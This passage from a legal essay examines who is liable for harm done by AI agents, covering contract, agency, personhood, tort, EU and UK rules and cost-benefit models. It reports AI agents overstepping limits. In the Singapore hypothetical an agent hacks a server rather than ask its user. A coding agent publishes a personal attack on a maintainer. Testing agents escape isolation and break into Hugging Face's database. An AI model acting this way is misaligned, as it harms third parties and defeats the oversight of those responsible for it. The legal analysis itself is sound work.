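The case could affect many people, since Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 Lin dismissed some claims but kept most of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings only allow the case to continue, and Mobley still has to prove that Workday was an agent and that its software discriminated.

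In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, treating the system as a tool helped its provider. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The judge found strong evidence that it had broken a federal anti-hacking law, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

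The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. It decided that Perplexity's users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers, and described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now returns to the lower court.

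The court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including tort (the law of civil wrongs). It also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon's next dispute may be with its own customers.

Perplexity's success doesn't help Workday much, because liability under the hacking law depends on who accessed a computer, while the employment laws explicitly mention agents. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. A provider that does enough will become the responsible party, but the threshold is still unknown.

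### A $50,000 order

Suppose a dental clinic tells its AI assistant to buy supplies for under $5,000. The assistant accepts a wholesaler's standard offer to deliver $50,000 of supplies over two years at normal prices. The wholesaler's software handles the sale and has no information about the limit.

| Approach | What decides the case | Does the contract bind the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | What the clinic told the assistant | No |
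| Apparent authority | What the clinic led the wholesaler to believe | Yes, if an order this large looks normal for the clinic |
| Tool of the user, including UETA | Whether the clinic was using the assistant to buy things | Yes, unless the wholesaler had reason to know of a mistake |
| UNCITRAL model law | What the clinic could expect and what the wholesaler should have known | Probably, because nothing warned the wholesaler |
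| *Quoine*, majority | What the wholesaler's programmer knew | Yes |
| *Quoine*, minority | Whether a reasonable trader would see a mistake | Probably, because the price is normal |

If the contract stands, the clinic might keep the $5,000 of supplies it needs and resell the other $45,000 worth at half price, losing $22,500. The clinic would struggle to escape the contract under any approach if it discovered the order and then used all the supplies.

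Suppose the assistant pays $50,000 for supplies that normally cost $5,000. The wholesaler should realise something has gone wrong, so the clinic has a good case under the UNCITRAL rule, apparent authority and the minority's test in *Quoine*. The wholesaler could still win under the majority's test, because its programmer may have written the pricing software months earlier without imagining such a sale.

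The clinic is also much safer if the assistant tells sellers about the limit, since a wholesaler that knows the limit can't reasonably believe that a $50,000 order is authorised. But the wholesaler may then price a package just under the limit, at $4,999. A bill by Senator Mark Warner, described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, would require consumer AI agents to have documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users. The documentation would help prove what the user allowed, but it would protect users against sellers only if the sellers could see it.

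Companies can deal with the problem in advance by contract. IMDA suggests that a company which reviews its agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel them within the week. A hospital chain might get such a term, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the wholesaler's standard conditions.

*Moffatt* would be relevant if the wholesaler's chatbot had promised that the clinic could cancel at any time. The wholesaler would then have to answer for its own software's false statement.

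### When the user has less control

If the clinic approved every order, the $50,000 purchase would be its own act. If it set a limit and let the assistant choose within it, the clinic could at least say the assistant had disobeyed. If it told the assistant only to keep the clinic stocked, it would have less control and a weaker excuse, because the assistant would have exceeded no limit. Giving up control doesn't necessarily reduce a user's responsibility, because the user chose to hand over the decision.

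The case for holding the user responsible is weaker when someone else controls the decision. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that secretly configures a shopping agent to favour retailers who share their revenue with it. Christina Lee, a law professor, calls such developers "shadow principals": their hidden instructions influence an agent that the user is supposed to control. If the clinic's assistant chose the $50,000 contract because its developer earned a commission, it would make much more sense to blame the developer than the clinic.

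The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also becomes harder to apply as assistants become more independent. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The assistant takes screenshots of the user's screen, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. An assistant that shopped for months without hearing from its user would look less like the user's tool.

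Singapore's discussion paper examines this problem in the most detail. IMDA convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community, who met between March and May 2026. They considered agency law only briefly, and most thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. A court can attribute an AI agent's acts to the person whose instructions it followed, but if the agent departs from its instructions, nobody may have intended what it did.

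The group tested this with a hypothetical case. Alice tells her agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before it does anything drastic. The server that holds her personal details is down, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other people's data. The agent writes in its reasoning that it should ask Alice, but that she is asleep and the class may soon be full.

The hacking is hard to attribute to Alice, because she had told the agent to ask first. Under its provider's terms of use, she is responsible for everything it does, but the server's owner never agreed to those terms. The agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable explanation of why it hacked the server, since a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its actions.

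The group thought the hacking could have happened even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. Some members argued that AI agents are known to be unpredictable, so the people who develop and use them should be treated as having accepted the risk. That would make it easier to hold somebody responsible, but it would not settle whether that should be Alice or the companies that built her agent. Members also worried that each company would use disclaimers to pass the risk on until it reached the user.

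They also doubted that *Quoine* would work for modern AI agents. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same result. A programmer's intentions reveal much less about a language model that can choose something the programmer never considered. But if users could escape a contract whenever their agent surprised them, suppliers would have little reason to deal with AI agents.

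### Judging AI by how it behaves

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose treating AI programs as agents that have no intentions. The law would instead judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards, such as whether a person who acted the same way would have taken reasonable care. The people and companies that build and use the programs would be responsible. They argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with a machine.

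The proposal would change little in the clinic's case, because contract law already uses a mostly objective test. If the assistant's message looks like an acceptance, the wholesaler can generally rely on it. The proposal matters more where the law requires intent. Suppose the assistant obtains credit by giving the wholesaler false information about the clinic's income. Nobody at the clinic meant to deceive the wholesaler, but a court could treat the deception as intentional if a reasonable person would have known the information was misleading. The disadvantage is that the clinic might be liable for fraud when it was only careless.

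In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. A principal may know less than its agent, give it unclear authority, receive disloyal service or lose track of work that the agent passes to others. The clinic gave unclear authority if it never said whether "under $5,000" applied to each order or to a whole year's orders. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and punishment will work on systems that make decisions quickly and can't explain them well. He thinks AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to make their activity visible and establish who is liable for it.

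Deven Desai and Mark Riedl rely more on engineering. The Regulatory Review reports that they want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting. The clinic could then reject a plan to spend $50,000. This works well for a few large purchases but is too slow for thousands of small ones.

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors want AI agents in high-stakes settings to obey the law themselves, even when breaking it would help their users. According to The Regulatory Review, the law could impose duties directly on these agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers wouldn't have to translate every rule into code, because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language.

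An agent of this kind should refuse to hack into the server for Alice. It would help the clinic less, since spending more than a customer wanted isn't usually illegal. An AI agent also can't pay a fine, so somebody still has to make developers build agents that obey the law and check that they do.

### Whether the system could be a legal person

The law could instead make the system a legal person. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds or bodies, so whether an AI system should be one is partly a practical question.

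Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) imagines a program that first advises a human trustee, then makes nearly all the decisions and finally becomes the trustee itself. One objection was that a program couldn't compensate people for its mistakes, and Solum answered that it could be insured. Another was that it couldn't exercise judgement when something unexpected happened. Solum thought that depended on what such systems turned out to be able to do. That objection is weaker now than in 1992, though Alice's agent is an example of bad judgement in an unexpected situation.

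In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. By 2020 Parliament had decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that existing company law might already allow something close to it:

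1. A person creates a limited liability company, a common type of American business with flexible rules.
2. The company's operating agreement requires it to do whatever an AI system decides.
3. The person transfers money and other property to the company.
4. The person leaves, so that the company has no members.

The company would remain a legal person and could own property, perhaps including the AI system that controlled it, but the system would still own nothing. Critics object that legislatures never meant to allow companies without people, and many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks careful drafting can avoid such rules. Even so, a developer interested only in profit has no reason to take the fourth step, because that would mean giving the company away.

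In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They worry that a system with its own goals but no rights may have nothing to gain from peace with humans, and they think trade would give it something to lose.

Suppose a system could gain $5 billion by attacking people, or $1 billion a year by trading with them. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, permanent trade is worth $10 billion today, so the system does better by trading. If people could confiscate its earnings at any time, trade would be worth much less. The argument depends on people having something worth buying and on the system being unable to take much more by force, so it may fail for the most powerful systems, which are the ones Salib and Goldstein most want to make safe.

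Property rights for AI would also affect whether developers build it. If a system kept half of what its developer would otherwise have earned, the general system in the first example would go from an expected profit of $80 billion to an expected loss of $45 billion. A company that cared only about profit would therefore oppose these rights, or make the system sign over most of its income in advance.

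Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws prevent a court from declaring that an AI system is a person, but they wouldn't necessarily stop somebody from putting one in charge of an ordinary company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would rule out personhood and also stop AI systems from running companies or owning property.

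### Whether personhood would protect owners

The main objection to personhood is that it would let owners avoid paying for what their systems do. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this argument in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). If the clinic's assistant were a legal person and had made the $50,000 contract in its own name, the wholesaler would have to collect from the assistant. If the assistant had only $5,000, the other $45,000 would go unpaid, even though the clinic chose the assistant and stood to benefit from its work.

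Supporters reply that the law could require the assistant to have insurance or a minimum amount of money before it signed anything. A $50,000 reserve would protect the wholesaler. But the clinic would probably have to provide that money, which would remove much of the attraction for owners. It would also be hard to choose the right amount, because a system that orders dental supplies might also hack into a server.

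Another reply is that legislatures could make the system liable without releasing its owner, so that the wholesaler could sue both. That answers the objection, but the wholesaler gains very little from being able to sue the system if everything the system has came from the owner.

Defenders of personhood can also point out that companies already protect their owners in this way. A developer can put a risky AI system in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts make the parent company pay only in unusual cases, such as fraud. Personhood therefore wouldn't create a new kind of problem, and a company that wants protection from its system's debts can already get much of it by setting up a subsidiary, which takes little paperwork.

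## Finding who pays when the system does harm

The wholesaler that supplied the dental clinic could sue on a contract. Someone injured by an AI system often has no contract with the company that built it, and so has to rely on tort law.

Suppose a hospital rents an AI system that chooses drug doses. The system gives a patient ten times the right dose, and she suffers losses of $1 million. Her lawyer could work through the case in five steps:

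1. Identify the harm. Courts compensate physical injuries more readily than purely financial losses, which some rules exclude completely.
2. List everyone who might be responsible, and what each of them knew and controlled.
3. Read the contracts. The developer's contract with the hospital may decide which of them finally bears the cost, but it can't normally take away the patient's rights.
4. Try each ground of liability against each possible defendant.
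5. Divide the loss if several of them are liable.

| Possible defendant | What it controls | What the patient might accuse it of |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and safeguards | Releasing a system that confuses units of weight |
| Deployer (the hospital) | How the system is used | Letting it set doses without a pharmacist's check |
| Cloud host | The computers, and sometimes the choice of models | Offering the model after reports of dangerous errors |
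| User (the doctor) | The individual decision | Ignoring a warning on the screen |

Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that the developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards. But he would hold a doctor responsible for relying on a tool whose error rate she knew. If the developer always paid, it might refuse to release an imperfect but useful tool.

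### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that the defendant could have foreseen an injury of that kind.

A duty of care is easy to establish for dosing software, since anyone who sells or uses it ought to think about patients. It is harder to establish when a general model causes a stranger to lose money but injures no one.

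American courts often judge reasonable care with a test named after Judge Learned Hand, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose more testing would have cost the developer $2 million and removed a 1 per cent chance of $500 million of harm. The testing would have prevented $5 million of expected harm, so the developer was careless to skip it. If the chance was only 0.1 per cent, the expected harm was $500,000 and skipping the testing was reasonable. With a new model, nobody may know which probability is right.

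A patient harmed by an AI system doesn't always have to explain what went wrong inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from that without examining the car's data. A tenfold overdose might justify the same inference, but a missed tumour on an unclear scan probably wouldn't, because even a good system would miss some.

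Causation is hard to prove because even a carefully built system makes mistakes. Suppose the dosing system makes serious errors in 5 per cent of difficult cases, and proper testing would have reduced that to 3 per cent. The chance that carelessness caused this patient's injury is then 40 per cent. Courts ordinarily award nothing unless that chance exceeds 50 per cent. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which courts award the loss multiplied by the probability that carelessness caused it.

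| Error rate with proper testing | Chance that carelessness caused the injury | Award under the ordinary rule | Award for loss of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| 2% | 60% | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| 3% | 40% | Nothing | $400,000 |
| 4% | 20% | Nothing | $200,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, a developer whose carelessness caused 40 per cent of the injuries could avoid paying for any of them. The loss-of-chance rule solves that problem, but somebody still has to estimate the error rate of a carefully built system that never existed. Many American states accept the rule in medical cases, but in 2005 England's highest court refused to apply it to a late cancer diagnosis.

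Foreseeability depends on how precisely a court describes the harm. A developer can predict that a dosing system will sometimes get a dose wrong, even if it can't predict every wrong answer. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts Lior's argument that a general kind of failure can be foreseeable, but thinks this doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a developer and a user when neither expected what the agent did.

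### Defective products

Product liability lets the patient sue a manufacturer she never dealt with. In the United States, liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from what its maker intended, as a cracked bottle does. For a design defect, she usually has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to proving negligence. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger.

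Most harmful AI output comes from training, so courts usually treat it as a design problem. Herbosch would instead treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. This would help victims, but the analogy is awkward because every copy of a model has the same weights, and a badly trained model may be exactly what its developer meant to sell. Courts would also need a standard for adequate data, and the parties could be back to arguing about reasonable care.

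Warnings help a doctor, who can check a recommended dose, but they do little for a pedestrian in the path of an autonomous car or a user who can't tell when a complicated system is likely to fail.

### The chatbot suits

Chatbot makers are now the main defendants in AI product liability cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued a companion chatbot company and Google, which had close ties to it, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

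The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. The ruling still helps other families because it shows that a design claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. OpenAI blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Misuse is an argument for reducing or refusing damages because of what the user did. The claim that his use was unforeseeable looks weaker, since a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be in crisis. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, but they make exceptions.

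In a more recent suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her medication before her death. They are trying to prove a design defect from OpenAI's own rules. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text in OpenAI's rulebook, but that the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard she needed.

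That is good evidence that a stricter rule was technically possible, but not that it would have been better overall. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and a strict ban would have stopped many harmless and useful answers. A narrower rule against helping people stop prescribed medication would be easier to defend as a reasonable alternative.

Governments are suing as well. Florida's complaint of June 2026 has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and names Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). British Columbia alleges in its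 own suit that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That claim depends less on whether the chatbot was defective, because it concerns what OpenAI did with its knowledge of a user.

### Dangerous activities and employees

People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, can be strictly liable. American courts consider whether the activity is uncommon and whether it carries a high risk of serious harm even when done with reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that under current law, courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. Ordinary chatbot use is also too common to qualify. Testing an agent that can break into computers, with its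 safeguards switched off, is a much better candidate.

Some lawyers compare AI systems to animals. In many common-law countries, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, while a dog's owner may be liable only if he was careless or knew the dog was dangerous. Solicitors Journal suggests that a predictable tool is like the dog, and that a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions is like a more dangerous animal. Even under the rule for dogs, a developer whose agents have already attacked other people's computers might be liable if they do it again, because it knew they might.

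Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers themselves did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, doesn't transfer easily to AI because an AI system isn't a legal person that can commit a wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, reached that view in July 2026, but noted that an employer may still be liable for an employee's use of AI. If a doctor carelessly accepts a dose suggested by an AI system, for example, the hospital that employs the doctor pays for the mistake.

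The hospital may also have a non-delegable duty, meaning that it remains responsible for the patient's care even when it gives the work to a competent contractor. The taskforce expanded its discussion of such duties in the final version of its statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). These duties could become important if hospitals and schools start replacing staff with AI agents, because a victim who can rely on one doesn't need to argue that the agent should be treated as an employee.

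Yao would borrow more from employment law. Employers generally don't pay for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", as when a delivery driver abandons his route to visit a friend. Yao applies this idea to an AI agent that changes its goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with its user. The proposal also adds strict product liability, which would shift the cost to the developer.

A test based on whether an agent stayed within its assigned task works best when its instructions were clear. Yao discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, and didn't read the post before the agent published it. Because blogging was part of the task, a court might well decide that the agent had stayed within it. The operator could also be negligent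 for letting the agent publish without review.

### New rules in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would make the dosing case much easier for a European patient. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The patient would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

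Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

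A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. The developer of a cloud system therefore has continuing responsibilities. A potentially important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Countries may restrict this defence under strict conditions, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). How far it protects developers will depend on whether courts treat unpredictable behaviour as an undiscoverable defect or as a known weakness of AI models.

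The directive leaves many losses uncovered. Only people can claim, so a company whose computers an agent has damaged gets nothing under it. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), but excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their own AI agents cause, and the directive won't change that.

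Member states must put the directive into national law, and some are late. Germany had taken significant steps by October while Spain was still at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both sets of rules for about ten years.

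The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let victims in negligence cases who proved fault and harm rely on a presumption that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Italy has since adopted a similar presumption, along with disclosure rules, in a decree in force since 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

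In October members of the European Parliament split over whether to revive EU-wide rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in your house. The remark is a fair reply to the claim that new technology deserves an exemption, but chargers are already covered by the Product Liability Directive, and so is AI from December. The case for more rules has to rest on what the directive leaves out, such as harm to companies. The debate has also turned to harm during testing, before a developer sells anything, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

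EU regulators can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for breaching the AI Act. For OpenAI, which had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $390 million. Victims would still have to bring their own claims to recover their losses.

### Britain and the United States

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules of English law can deal with most cases of AI harm without a special regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Its non-binding statement covers unintended harm (Slaughter and May, *New statement on liability for AI harms*).

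In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products under Britain's strict liability rules. The taskforce describes existing law, while the commission asks whether to improve it, so the two bodies don't necessarily disagree. The commission's final report is due in late 2027, so British patients will have to wait for any change.

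Since the start of 2026, a California law called AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper (2025) notes that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can therefore still argue that nobody could have expected the system to act as it did, which may bring back much of the barred defense.

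A 2025 draft of another Californian law, SB 813, would have given developers with certified systems a defence against certain civil claims, according to Pillsbury. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a framework for independent safety assessments, and the draft's defence may not have survived. Even without that defence, a thorough assessment would be useful evidence of reasonable care, and an unfavourable assessment that the developer ignored would help the victim.

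Congress hasn't settled who pays for AI harm. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed to protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough information about those systems. Axios describes the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal AI law so far. A Senate child safety bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care with features that keep minors engaged, but the version the House passed omits that duty.

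### Whether existing law is enough

Herbosch thinks existing law should be adjusted rather than replaced. AI is complicated and unpredictable, but courts already deal with uncertain causes in medicine and with products that victims can't inspect. Yao thinks traditional tort law breaks down when an AI agent plans many steps by itself, because the agent may follow a path the user didn't choose and the developer didn't foresee.

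The overdose case supports Herbosch's argument. The danger was known, precautions were possible, and the hospital could have asked a pharmacist to check. Expert witnesses might be expensive, but the questions are familiar to courts. Herbosch does admit that present law gives developers too little incentive to be safe unless courts or legislatures make the changes he proposes.

The hacked booking server from the Singapore discussion supports Yao's argument better. If the user, the provider and the developer all took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the server's owner with the loss. This can also happen in ordinary accidents, but it should become more common as agents do more work without instructions.

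Yao's practical proposals fit within existing law, because a negligence court could adopt all of them as standards of reasonable care. Yao proposes that courts use records of the agent's actions to find where it departed from its task, and that they expect developers to build agents that check their limits, show how certain they are and keep good logs.

Neither argument is sufficient for human-level AI. Herbosch limits *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) to existing and foreseeable systems, which he describes as capable only of specific tasks, and excludes artificial general intelligence. He also accepts that rapid progress may require more fundamental reform, with more attention to the agent's own behaviour. The more a system can do, the harder it is to identify a precaution that would have prevented a particular harm. Existing law is therefore most reliable for the narrower systems that a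 developer might build instead of human-level AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's main database, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). OpenAI later described this as evidence that agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

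There are few possible defendants because OpenAI developed, deployed and used the system. Hugging Face's likely losses are the cost of investigating the break-in, repairing its systems and dealing with any exposed data. The table covers a possible claim by Hugging Face for these losses.

| Ground | In Hugging Face's favour | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Evidence of earlier warnings and missing safeguards | A court may treat the loss as purely financial |
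| Defective product | The agents didn't stay within their test | OpenAI was testing them, not selling them to Hugging Face |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Testing hacking agents without their usual safeguards is risky and unusual | The known harm isn't physical |
| Vicarious liability | OpenAI's staff designed and supervised the test | Hugging Face has to show that the staff were careless |

Negligence looks like the strongest claim. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that during testing OpenAI removed safeguards it uses in its public models, and that it ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If the state proves the second allegation, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected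 an escape. AB 316 would also stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense to a civil claim in California.

OpenAI calls the incident unprecedented and says every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. These claims may help it show the technology was hard to control, but following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

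Product liability would be little use to Hugging Face in Europe or the United States. The EU directive excludes claims by companies. Product liability also normally begins when a product reaches the market, and the more capable of the models hadn't been released. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the other accounts describe an internal test.

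California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an investigation and a subpoena. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had told it of more than 80 times the company lost control of agents during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has published a technical report and an independent one. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

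The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove Hugging Face's losses as Hugging Face would. It wants a court to order changes and the return of money people lost, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the risky practices, the Associated Press reports. The total penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the number of incidents. It would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled customers.

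Other states may follow. More than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and a coalition of them told Altman in a letter that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Computer crime laws are a less obvious fit because they usually require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

### Open-weight models

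OpenAI could stop its own agents once it noticed the attack, but the developer of an open-weight model can't stop agents running on copies that other people have downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and users can remove the safeguards from the old one.

A negligence claim has to focus on the decision to release the model's weights. The victim would ask what the developer knew about the model's dangerous abilities, how thoroughly it tested them and whether it should have kept the weights private. The developer would reply that somebody else modified the model and chose to misuse it. That defence is good if the modification was surprising, but weaker if people routinely remove safeguards within days of a release, because the developer should then have tested the model without them.

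The EU directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model is probably safe from liability under it, but a large company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may not be. A business that builds the free model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer.

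Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud and harms another company. Suppose the loss is $10 million and the business has only $1 million. A court blames the business for 70 per cent of the loss, the developer for 20 per cent and the cloud host for 10 per cent.

| Rule for dividing the loss | Business pays | Developer and host pay | Victim recovers |
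|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $1m | $3m | $4m |
| Each can be liable for the whole loss | $1m | $9m | $10m |

In California, a victim can generally recover all their financial losses from any one of the parties at fault, so a developer that was only 20 per cent to blame could end up paying most of the bill. Other states divide the bill according to fault or use a mixture of the two rules. The victim still has to prove that the developer and the host did something wrong, and a host that only rented out computers is unlikely to be liable. Lior thinks a host may deserve a share of the liability when its own choices contributed to the harm, for example if it recommended the model for work it knew the model did badly.

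## Working out how liability changes the decision to build

Damages that a company couldn't pay don't deter it, and if the harm is large enough, even the richest developer is judgment-proof. What a company expects to pay in a year is

expected liability = chance of harm × chance that a court holds the company liable × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion a year. But a developer with $200 billion of assets can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $2 billion a year, and at most $1 billion if it has an even chance of winning in court.

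Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes two ways a defendant can avoid paying damages. A "disappearing defendant" avoids a judgment, perhaps because nobody can prove what went wrong, while a judgment-proof defendant loses in court but can't pay. Better records of what AI agents do would help with the first problem but not the second.

In the first example, a company expected a general system to bring in $100 billion more than it cost, before damages, and a narrower system to earn $58 billion after damages. The general system had a 50 per cent chance of working. Suppose that, if it works, it carries the danger described above for ten years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the present value of the expected harm is about $120 billion if the system works, or $60 billion after allowing for the chance that it doesn't.

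| What the company pays for | Expected damages | General system, expected profit | What the company builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | $60bn | $40bn | Narrower |
| Harm up to the value of its assets | $6bn | $94bn | General |
| The same, with an even chance of winning in court | $3bn | $97bn | General |

Liability changes the decision only in the first row, and no court can make a company pay ten times what it owns.

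### The judgment-proof problem

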